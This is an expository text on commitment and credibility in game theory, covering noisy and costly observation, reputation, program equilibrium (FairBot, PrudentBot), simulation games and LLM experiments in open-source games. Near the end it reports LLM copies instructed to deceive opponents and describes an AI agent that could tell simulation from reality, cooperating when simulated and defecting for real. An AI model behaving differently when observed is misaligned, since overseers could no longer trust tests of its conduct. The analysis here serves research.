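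If the follower is certain that the leader picks C, she dismisses any report of S and picks C, and he then does best to pick C. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that neither player randomises. Each player gets 4, the same as if the leader had not moved first.

The argument holds even if the report is wrong only one time in a million, because it just requires that a report of C could be a mistake. But when she sees his move perfectly, a report of C proves that he didn't pick S, and she has to change her mind.

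The follower can treat the leader's action as a constant either because she has seen him pick S or because she worked out beforehand that he would. If she has seen it, he can't change what she enters in her calculation without changing his action, but if she predicted it, he can act differently and her entry stays the same. Suppose he announces the night before that he will pick S, and she believes him completely. She will then pick S whatever she hears later, which gives him a reason to break his word. The hitchhiker could safely refuse to pay because he was already in town, whereas this leader can safely renege before the follower has even chosen, because her choice no longer depends on the evidence.

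Noise does much less damage in Chicken. If Ben is certain that Anna will go straight, he swerves whatever he thinks he sees, and Anna still does best to go straight. Bagwell showed that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the game with simultaneous moves, and these include Anna going straight while Ben swerves. So a leader loses his advantage to noise only if he would rather have made a different move, given how the follower responds. Many useful commitments meet this condition, including the hitchhiker's promise and the Baron's threat to a countess who refuses.

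### A leader who is slightly unpredictable

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation.

To find it, we first need to know when the follower should pick S. Compared with picking C, she gains 1 if the leader has picked S and loses 1 if he has picked C. So she should pick S whenever she thinks the leader is more likely than not to have picked S.

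Suppose the report is right 99 per cent of the time, and the leader picks S with probability 0.99. If the report is C, either the leader picked C and the report is right, or the leader picked S and the report is wrong.

- He picked S and the report is wrong, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01.
- He picked C and the report is right, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99.

These are equal, so after a report of C she is indifferent and may as well randomise. After a report of S she is almost certain that he picked S, so she picks S too.

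The leader must also be indifferent between S and C, as the drivers were between their moves in Chicken. Let b be the probability that she picks S after a report of C. She then picks S with probability 0.99 + 0.01b if he picks S, and 0.01 + 0.99b if he picks C. He always gains 2 if she picks S rather than C, and 1 if he picks C rather than S himself. He is therefore indifferent when the first probability exceeds the second by one half, which makes b about 0.49. His expected payoff is then about 4.99, almost as much as he would get from a perfectly visible commitment.

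With a report that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, he picks S with probability 0.9, b falls to 0.375 and he expects 4.875. Turocy finds that this kind of equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three times in four. Below that, even a follower who believed every report would respond too weakly to his choice to make up for the 1 he gives up by picking S. (It exists again if the report is right at most one time in four, since a report that is usually wrong is just as informative once she reverses it.)

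The leader keeps his advantage by being slightly unpredictable. He picks S 99 per cent of the time and C just often enough to make a report of C worth taking seriously, which makes S worth picking. If he picked S 999 times in 1,000, the follower would ignore reports of C, and he would do better to pick C. If he picked S only 95 times in 100, she would believe every report of C, and he would do better to pick S more often. He has no reason of his own to choose exactly 99 per cent, but her responses push him back towards it.

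The pure equilibrium still exists, however, and so does a third, in which he picks S only 1 per cent of the time and expects a payoff of about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players select among equilibria. Under the combined theory, players select the equilibrium close to full commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to any number of leaders and followers. They found that, except in games with specially balanced payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome when there is a little noise.

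The leader wouldn't need to randomise if he sometimes made mistakes. Suppose he always means to pick S but picks C by accident 2 per cent of the time, and the report is wrong 1 per cent of the time. After a report of C, the chance that he picked C is about two in three, so she believes it and picks C. He knows this, so he has a good reason to aim for S. His mistakes make the report worth acting on as long as they are more common than errors in the report. Private information can have a similar effect. Maggi showed in 1999 that commitment may regain its value if the leader knows something relevant to his choice that the follower doesn't, because she can then no longer work out his move without observing it.

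### Paying to look

In 2004, Felix Várdy replaced the noise with a small fee that the follower must pay to see the leader's move, which she then sees perfectly. If she is certain that he picks S, she has nothing to learn by looking, so she doesn't pay. He then gains by picking C. In the pure equilibrium, both again pick C, however small the fee is.

Várdy found that a mixed equilibrium again restores the advantage. With Bagwell's payoffs and a fee of 0.01 for looking, the leader picks S 99 per cent of the time and the follower looks half the time, picking S whenever she doesn't look. Looking gains her 1 when he has picked C, which happens one time in a hundred, so her expected gain equals the fee. If he picks S, he gets 5 whether or not she looks. If he picks C, he gets 4 when she looks and 6 when she doesn't, which also averages 5. He therefore keeps the full value of commitment.

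This equilibrium requires a leader who is willing to randomise. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, study rivals who spend effort to win a prize, such as lobbyists seeking a favourable law. The first mover can spend any amount, and as he spends more, his expected profit rises to a single peak and then falls. So whatever he believes about how often his rival looks, one amount is best for him, and he won't randomise. His rival can work out that amount, so she doesn't pay to see it, and he spends what he would have spent if they had moved simultaneously.

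Ordinary competition between firms works the same way. Hildenbrand (2010), in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*, describes a market used in experiments. Two firms choose quantities, the price is 30 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 6 to make. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 8 units and earns 64. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the first makes 12 units and earns 72, while the second makes 6 and earns 36.

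Suppose the second firm expects 12 and doesn't pay to check. It makes 6, and the first firm can then earn 81 by making only 9. If the second firm expected 9, it would make 7.5, and the first would then prefer to make 8.25. Expected and actual output match only when each firm makes 8, so the leader loses the extra profit of 8 it would have earned by moving first. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that this loss occurs in many standard games of this type, including ones where firms compete on price as well as ones where they compete on quantity. They also show that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, for example if they tend towards better actions without always choosing the best one.

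A follower may still be willing to pay to observe something she can't predict. Morgan and Várdy compare the lobbying contest with a long-jump competition. The second jumper may know exactly how hard the first one tried, but the distance also depends on luck, so she will pay to see it before she jumps if the price is low enough. The first jumper's effort then influences her through the distance, even though she could have predicted the effort itself. In the lobbying contest, the follower can see only what her rival spent, and nobody learns whether the money worked until the vote.

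*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the second player chooses how precise a signal to buy, with more precise signals costing more. This contest has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment, and in it the first player always earns more than he would if the second player could see his effort for free. So the value of commitment collapses in Morgan and Várdy's contests partly because the second player must buy either a perfect view or none.

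### What people do in the laboratory

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Leaders earned 4.80 marks if both players picked S and 3.20 if both picked C. As in Bagwell's game, a leader gained by picking C whatever the follower picked, here by 1.60 marks, and a follower who saw the leader's move earned most by copying it.

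Three groups of forty students, half leaders and half followers, played five rounds, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In one group the followers saw the leaders' actual moves. In the other two they saw a report that was wrong 1 per cent of the time in one group and 10 per cent in the other. Each leader in these two groups wrote his move on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. He then drew one of a hundred numbered chips from an urn, and the number determined whether the experimenters wrote the right move or the wrong one on the outside. The follower wrote down her choice before opening the envelope. The table shows how many of the twenty leaders in each group picked S.

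| Round | No noise | 1 per cent noise | 10 per cent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| **2** | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| **3** | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| **4** | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| **5** | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Both noisy columns rise, though they would fall towards zero if people played Bagwell's pure equilibrium. At first most leaders in the 10 per cent group picked C, as he predicted, but in the last round as many of them picked S as in the group with no noise.

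Because the 10 per cent group's behaviour was still changing, Huck and Müller ran another session with the same noise, 22 new students and ten rounds. Three of the eleven leaders picked S in the first round and ten did in the second. The number fell to six in the third, then rose, and was nine in each of the last three rounds. The same two leaders chose C in each of those rounds, and they explained afterwards that it felt less risky. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

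Leaders in the group without noise had the most to gain from picking S, yet more of them picked C towards the end. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom. They had watched students who plainly understood the game after two rounds and couldn't see why they had to go on. They also mention a vague concern for fairness.

They attribute the noisy leaders' success to the followers, who mostly treated the report as if it were the move itself. After a report of S, followers picked C only about 8 per cent of the time. Ignoring the reports would have gained them very little. If every leader had picked S, a follower who believed every report would have lost 1.60 marks each time a report was wrong, an average of 1.6 pfennigs a round with 1 per cent noise and 16 pfennigs with 10 per cent.

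In practice, the followers were right to believe reports of C. In the last round with 1 per cent noise, one leader in twenty picked C, so a report of C had about an 84 per cent chance of being true. In the final rounds of the longer session, which had 10 per cent noise, two leaders in eleven picked C, and a report of C still had a two in three chance of being true. Like the accidental slips in the example above, the few leaders who chose C out of caution or curiosity gave the followers a reason to keep reading the envelopes, which gave the other leaders a reason to pick S.

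Huck and Müller think their experienced players may have reached van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. In the final rounds, 95 per cent of leaders picked S where the equilibrium predicts 99 per cent, and 82 per cent did where it predicts 90. The test found these figures consistent with the equilibrium, but with so few players it couldn't easily have ruled it out, and by then followers rarely saw a report of C. The figures would be much the same if most leaders picked S, a few didn't, and followers believed the reports they saw.

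Players might also have favoured the leader merely because they knew who had moved first. In *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller tested this explanation in a follow-up experiment and concluded that the quality of the report, rather than knowledge of the timing, accounts for the results.

The leader's success may not extend to larger games. According to Hildenbrand, the prediction that leaders keep their advantage was nearly perfect in the noisy experiments where each player had two actions. When Güth and colleagues gave each player twenty actions, the results were closer to those of experiments with thirteen quantities and no noise, where leaders produced less than the theory predicts and followers produced more. Leaders in those experiments didn't get their full advantage even without noise, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

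Morgan and Várdy also ran experiments in which followers had to pay a fee to see the leader's move. Leaders kept most of the value of commitment when the fee was low and lost it when the fee was high. This result is intuitive, but it fits neither equilibrium. In the pure equilibrium, any fee eliminates the leader's advantage. In the mixed equilibrium, followers look equally often at any fee low enough for the equilibrium to exist, because how often they look depends only on the leader's payoffs. In the experiments, followers looked less often as the fee rose. Some paid for information that a perfectly rational follower would have considered worthless, and this benefited the leaders.

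### Reputation in place of commitment

So far each follower has met the leader only once. If the leader plays many times, later followers can judge him by his past moves, and he may get the benefits of commitment without binding himself. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a result of this kind in 1989.

Suppose Bagwell's leader plays repeatedly, against a new follower each round. Each follower knows all his past moves but chooses at the same time as he does, so she can't see his current one. If this game is played only once, each player gets 4. Now suppose the followers assign a probability of 0.01 to his being a committed type, who always picks S. He is in fact an ordinary leader, free to choose his moves, and he decides to imitate the committed type.

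A follower picks S if she thinks the first mover is more than 50 per cent likely to pick it. Let p be her probability that he picks S, and m her probability that he is committed. The committed type always picks S, so when followers see him pick it, Bayes' rule raises m to m/p. If p was at most one half, m at least doubles.

Each such round at least doubles m, so six of them raise it from 0.01 to at least 0.64. As long as he keeps picking S, m never falls, so every later follower thinks it at least 64 per cent likely that he is committed, and therefore at least that likely that he will pick S. Followers can therefore doubt him in at most six rounds, though these needn't be the first six. If followers had initially put the chance that he is committed at one in a million, the limit would be nineteen.

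The leader gets at least 3 in each doubtful round and 5 in all the others. In the worst case, he needs twelve rounds to match the total he would have had from getting 4 every time. Over a hundred rounds, he averages at least 4.88. Since he can always choose to imitate the committed type, his expected average can't be lower than this in any equilibrium.

The followers can be right to enter S for the coming round even if they suspect that he is an ordinary leader protecting his reputation rather than a committed one. An ordinary leader makes a new decision each round, and he keeps to S because of what he would lose later. A single C would prove that he isn't committed. If followers then picked C for ever, he would gain 1 in the round where he reneged and lose 1 in every round after it. Keeping to S is worthwhile if he values each round's payoff at more than half as much as the previous round's.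 As in the repeated Newcomb problem, this reason disappears in a round that he knows is the last.

His reputation also depends on the followers' initial doubt. If they had been certain from the start that he was an ordinary leader, m would have been zero, and doubling would have left it at zero. They could then have kept picking C even after a hundred S moves in a row. A follower who is sure what kind of leader she faces learns nothing about him from his record, just as Bagwell's follower learns nothing from a report when she is sure of the move.

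### How a reputation fades

Noise makes reputation harder to lose in the short run. Suppose followers see past moves only through reports that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and are 99 per cent sure the leader is committed. Even if they expect an ordinary leader to pick C, a single report of C lowers their confidence only to about 92 per cent, because the report may well be a mistake. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that a sufficiently patient leader can still expect nearly the full value of commitment when followers see his actions imperfectly.

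But in the long run he loses the reputation. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that followers eventually become almost certain an ordinary leader isn't committed if they observe his actions with noise and he would prefer a different action given how they respond to the committed one.

The reason is close to Bagwell's. Suppose the reputation lasted forever. After enough reports, the followers would have noticed any lasting difference between this leader and a committed one, so they must expect him to pick S almost all the time. One more report of C would then barely change their minds, so he could pick C today, gain 1 and lose almost nothing later. He therefore won't pick S almost all the time, which contradicts what they expect.

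A single lapse is hard to detect, but repeated lapses become detectable over many rounds. Suppose the leader picks C one time in five. Followers are still right to pick S, because he picks it 80 per cent of the time. Over a hundred rounds, a committed leader would produce about 10 reports of C, all of them mistaken, while this one produces about 26. If followers know how an ordinary leader behaves and start out 99 per cent sure that this one is committed, that record lowers their confidence to about 0.3 per cent.

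The two results are compatible because they concern different times. A patient leader collects most of the benefit in the early rounds, and the theorem about fading doesn't establish how soon his reputation disappears. Once it has, the players end up in some equilibrium of the game in which everybody knows he is uncommitted. They may each get 4 from then on, though a repeated game can have other equilibria.

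A leader's reputation doesn't fade in this way if he has no wish to deviate. If Anna has a reputation for going straight, and the other drivers swerve, she has nothing to gain by swerving herself. A leader who does want to deviate may still keep a reputation if followers think he might have been replaced without their noticing. They can then never be sure which kind of leader they are facing, so they continue to learn from his recent moves.

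## Programs that read each other before playing

A reputation lets others predict an agent from its past behaviour. Programs can read each other's instructions instead, so each can respond to what the other is about to do even if they meet only once.

The usual test is a single game of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people each submit a program, each program receives the other's code, and the programs then choose simultaneously. Each payoff pair lists the row player's payoff first.

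| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always pays more, so without any code to read, both players defect and get 1.

The simplest programs ignore the code they receive. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the one that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot. An opponent can recognise either constant from a single line of code. Against any program that plays its best response, CooperateBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 1. Being easy to predict doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best response to either constant is to defect, whereas Anna gained by throwing away her steering wheel because Ben's best response was the move she wanted.

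### Cooperating with a copy

A program can be completely predictable and still treat different opponents differently. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) uses the fact that a program can be both run and read. His program compares its own text with the other program's, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they aren't.

If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. Howard and McAfee described programs of this kind in the 1980s, and Barasz and colleagues later named them CliqueBots.

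Tennenholtz proved that the method can also produce any other payoffs the players could get by choosing their actions independently, at random or otherwise, provided that each gets at least the minimum the other could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. The shared program could defect half the time when it plays for Row and always cooperate when it plays for Column. Row would then average 4 and Column 1.5. Column might dislike this, but submitting a different program would earn Column at most 1. If Row submits this version and Column submits the one that pays 3 each, the texts differ and both get 1 because, like Ada and Leo dividing their $100, they have committed to different bargains.

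The programs may fail to match even when the players want the same thing. If one copy contains an extra comment, the two copies defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. The author can list other acceptable programs, but only those they thought of in advance.

### How two FairBots come to cooperate

A program would do better to respond to what its opponent does than to how the opponent's code is written. Shops do something like this when they promise to match any competitor's price. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that these promises can sustain a monopoly price, because competitors have already committed to match any cut a seller makes to win customers.

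If two programs each run the other and copy its move, neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although they seem to have the same problem, since each cooperates only if the other provably does. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

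1. Suppose S has a proof. Then there is also a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, and one that the second does.
2. Each FairBot cooperates if it can find a proof that the other cooperates. So if S has a proof, S is true. Anyone can prove this conditional statement by reading the two programs.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S.
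4. So S has a proof. Each FairBot finds that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The argument for the third step is short. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then S is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of S, and by step 2, S is then true. So if L has a proof, S is true. That is what L means, so we have proved L, and S follows.

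The FairBots therefore don't have to wait for each other, because they both look for the same finite piece of text, and it exists. Vladimir Slepnev, who turned Drescher's problem into one about proofs, first proved this result. The two programs can be in different languages and use somewhat different axioms. They can also stop searching at a maximum length, if it is large enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches.

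The result depends on what each program does by default. Suppose we rewrote each program to defect if it found a proof that the other defects, and to cooperate otherwise. The same four steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", would lead both to defect.

Nesov's agent, which avoids foreseeing its own decision, could also cooperate if it proved that the other program would match whatever it did. He concludes that making decisions entirely unpredictable would hurt both players.

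### Why PrudentBot exploits the constant

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could safely defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the extra 2. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot passes the first test and fails the second, because it cooperates with everyone. FairBot passes both. It defects against DefectBot because it never finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to assume that FairBot's proof system is consistent, so it needs an extra axiom for the second test, like the one the weak predictor had.

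The table shows what the program in each row gets from the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot against each of the five opponents. CliqueBot does better than PrudentBot only against another CliqueBot.

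FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so it can distinguish them only by checking how they treat a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that any program limited to proofs about how its opponent treats it must cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, though it may seem mean to exploit an opponent for being trustworthy. Their reason is that CooperateBot's action doesn't depend on anything its opponent does. They give the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put them in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, and the person would "cooperate" by going out and infecting their friends. Nobody thinks they owe the virus this. But if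 the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, the person would have a reason to bargain with it.

Even PrudentBot isn't best against every program. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 3 from TrollBot and PrudentBot gets 1. Barasz and colleagues don't expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally, but for any program, somebody could write an opponent that punishes it.

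### Cooperating by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a way to make simulation work. Its proposed program cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does.

Suppose two copies meet. The first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. But each new run has a probability e of cooperating without starting another, so the chain eventually ends. On average it contains 1/e runs, just as it takes six rolls on average to get a six. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs cooperate for any e above zero.

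If DefectBot plays against this program, it gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4e. It would have got 3 by cooperating, so always defecting is better only if e is above 1/2. A program that occasionally defects at random gains 2 each time it defects against a cooperating opponent. But the opponent's simulation of it will also occasionally defect, and the opponent will then defect too. The program loses 3 each time this happens, which is about 1 − e times as often as it gains 2. Occasional defection is therefore better than always cooperating if e is above 1/3, which makes it a slightly greater danger than DefectBot.

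Lowering e protects Oesterheld's program better against DefectBot but lengthens the chain of runs when the program plays a copy of itself. With e at 1 per cent, DefectBot averages only 1.04, but the chain averages 100 runs. With e at 10 per cent, DefectBot averages 1.4 and the chain averages only 10 runs.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In his program, the innermost simulation serves as the first round. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), he shows that his program also cooperates with proof-based FairBots, so players don't all have to choose the same method.

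The method is harder to extend to three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that the program can't simulate more than one opponent of its own kind without risking endless recursion. If each run starts two more with probability 1 − e, and e is below 1/2, each run starts more than one new run on average. The number of runs then tends to grow, and the calculation may never finish.

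### Paying to simulate

In the games discussed so far, programs could read each other for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) instead lets one player pay a fee to learn exactly what the other will do.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest it. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her $100,000 and Bobble makes $150,000. If she can't simulate the assistant, she walks away and neither gains anything. If she has access to its code, she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in isolation and see what it would do.

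If Bobble were certain to cooperate, Alice wouldn't pay to look, just like the followers who had to pay to see a leader's move. Bobble would then defect. So both randomise in the equilibrium where they do business. Looking saves Alice $100,000 whenever the assistant would have defected, so she is indifferent about paying $7,000 to look if that happens 7 per cent of the time. Bobble makes $25,000 by cooperating, or $150,000 by defecting when Alice hasn't looked, so it is indifferent if she trusts it without looking one time in six. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

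If the fee falls to $1,000, Bobble defects only 1 per cent of the time and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. She looks just as often as before, like the followers in Várdy's game. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away without looking exists at either fee.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players in any game where lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could visibly bind itself to one action. Except in certain games with tied payoffs, the option to simulate creates an equilibrium that both prefer, as long as using it lowers the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount.

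### When simulation does harm

In a zero-sum game, simulation can't help the player being simulated. Suppose Bob picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and Alice tries to guess it. He pays her $1 if she is right; otherwise she pays him $1. Without simulation, he gains 80 cents a game on average. If she can easily simulate him to find out his number, he loses $1 every time.

The ability to simulate can also hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and optional. In each payoff pair, the simulator's payoff comes first.

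| | Simulated player picks left | Simulated player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator picks up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator picks down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the simulated player whatever the simulator does, so the simulator picks down and gets 2. If the simulator will look and respond, the simulated player does better to pick right, and the simulator's best response is up, which gives it 1. Both outcomes are equilibria when simulation is free. If someone paid the simulator to look, only the outcome that is worse for the simulator would remain. By making it easy to see the other player's move, the simulator has given that player the power to commit. Schelling's bargainer avoided giving the other side that power by being unable to receive mail.

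Simulation can leave both players worse off. Suppose Alice invites Bob to start a business that would earn them 100 each, and Bob would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. Without simulation, Alice would leave the account alone, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send her to prison. If she can cheaply simulate Bob choosing the password, she will steal the money. Bob foresees this and turns her down, so neither earns anything.

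### Randomness that a simulation can't predict

A simulation may reveal the odds with which a program chooses its action without revealing the action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The unpredictability protects Bob's password, because Alice would learn from simulating him only that he picks four letters at random, but it can also destroy trust.

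Suppose Alice is deciding whether to trust Bob's robot to invest her money. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. She can pay $2,000 to learn how often the robot cooperates.

A robot that always cooperates would win Alice's trust, but so would one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and the second would earn Bob more. He can keep lowering the rate to 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent, where trusting the robot earns Alice nothing on average. At that rate she can't recover the $2,000 cost of simulating the robot, so she has no reason to simulate it. If she doesn't simulate it, Bob would always defect, so she walks away.

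Alice benefits if she can trust the robot partially without the robot detecting it. Suppose that with partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. She prefers partial trust once the robot's cooperation rate falls below 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. Bob makes more from full trust, so he lowers the rate no further. At that rate Alice earns an average of about $5,900 from full trust, which more than covers the fee.

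In the equilibrium, Bob still spends 8 per cent of his plays submitting a robot that always defects, to catch Alice when she hasn't simulated it. Alice simulates his robot a little under a third of the time and otherwise trusts it partially. She gains about $3,400 on average and he gains about $17,200, whereas neither would gain anything without simulation. Partial trust gives Alice a profitable alternative, which stops Bob from taking all the gains from her trust.

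Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't help both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. They also show that there is probably no quick general way to tell whether simulation will help in a given game.

### Language models as authors and readers

Until recently, research on these games was mostly theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well large language models read and write such programs.

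The reading test used 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and the programs were then run to check. To make sure the models weren't relying on helpful names, the test also included versions without comments or class names, and versions with random strings in place of every name. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time on the versions without class names and 84.2 per cent on the scrambled ones. Mistral Small was right 40.2 per cent of the time on the original code when it answered immediately, and 79.7 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. Models did significantly worse on programs that chose at random. Newer models would probably do better, but 88 per cent accuracy still means misjudging about one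 program in eight.

For the writing test, copies of the model Kimi K2 played in pairs. In each of ten stages, every copy wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game, after seeing the opponent's program from the previous stage. While running, the new program could also read the opponent's current code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

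The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The copies still responded to their opponents between stages. Another language model judged that only 9.9 per cent of the later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. In a second game, where players move around a grid to collect coins and can take each other's, the programs mostly became more complicated. One predicted its opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing.

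Copies told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate what would happen if successful types became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

These results don't show that language models can cooperate as FairBots do. Each match has ten rounds, so a program can respond to its opponent's last move without needing to read any code. Tit for tat is also common in the text that models learn from. A single round would better test whether models can use their opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that in an earlier experiment, agents that learned by trial and error failed to settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to each other.

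*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models to interpret opponents' programs, but improves the programs through written feedback instead of relying mainly on prompts.

### Swapping the code

All these results assume that each player runs the program they show. Suppose both players show FairBot, but one secretly runs DefectBot. The cheat gets 5 instead of 3, and the other gets 0. If both can do this without being caught, both will, and they are back to getting 1 each.

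Oesterheld said on the podcast AXRP that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI than for people, because developers can change an AI's source code. But a developer who can change the code to make a commitment can also change it back. A running program with no branch for defecting can't renege, but its owner can still renege by replacing it, so the decision variable has moved from the program to the owner.

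Tennenholtz has a shared computer run the same files that it compares, so a player can't swap in a different program between the comparison and the run. However, he adds that this computer needn't have the authority to carry out the chosen actions. If it only prints "cooperate" and leaves the player to act, the player can still defect.

A fine can deter players from swapping programs if inspectors sometimes compare the running code with the displayed code. Swapping raises a player's payoff by 2, so if inspectors check one game in ten, the fine has to be above 20. The other player doesn't need to be certain that the displayed code is the code that runs. If the opponent shows FairBot but secretly runs DefectBot with probability s, submitting FairBot earns an average of 3(1 − s), while openly submitting DefectBot earns 1. FairBot is therefore the better choice as long as s is below two thirds.

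Kovařík and colleagues warn that simulation also works only if the agent can't tell a simulation from the real game, and that this may become harder to ensure as AI systems grow more capable. An agent that could tell the difference could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, without anyone changing its code. Someone who read the code might notice the branch that did this, if the program were simple enough to follow.

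## A guard whose patrol can be anticipated

Two FairBots gain by reading each other's code because each cooperates if the other does. A guard and a burglar want opposite things, so the guard can lose if the burglar can predict where she will be.

Suppose the guard can cover only one of two targets each night. If the burglar attacks the uncovered target, the guard loses 3 if it is A or 1 if it is B, and the burglar gains the same amount. The table shows the guard's loss.

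| | Burglar attacks A | Burglar attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard covers A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Guard covers B** | 3 | 0 |

If the guard always covers A, she loses 1 because the attacker goes to B. If she always covers B, he attacks A and she loses 3. Suppose instead that she covers A with probability p, and he knows p but not where she is tonight. She loses 3(1 − p) on average if he attacks A, and p if he attacks B. These are equal when p is 3/4, and she then loses 0.75 on average whichever target he attacks. At any other value of p, she would lose more than 0.75 on average at one of the targets, and he will attack that one.

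In a zero-sum game, a player's loss from being predictable is the difference between the best average result she can guarantee by randomising and the best she can guarantee without it. For the guard, the difference is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and the first wins $1 from the second if the coins match and loses $1 if they don't. A player who always shows heads loses $1 every time to an opponent who knows it, but a player who tosses the coin breaks even on average, so the difference is $1.

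Predictability does less harm when one target matters far more than the other. Suppose an attack does damage a at the main target, A, and b at the lesser one. A guard who always covers A loses b, while the best random mixture loses ab/(a + b) on average, so being predictable adds b²/(a + b) to the loss. With b = 1, raising a from 3 to 30 shrinks that extra loss from 0.25 to about 0.03, because the guard should then be at A almost every night anyway.

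### A constant distribution

The guard who covers A three nights in four is also a constant. The burglar can use 3/4 in his calculation, but it doesn't help him, because both targets are worth 0.75 to him.

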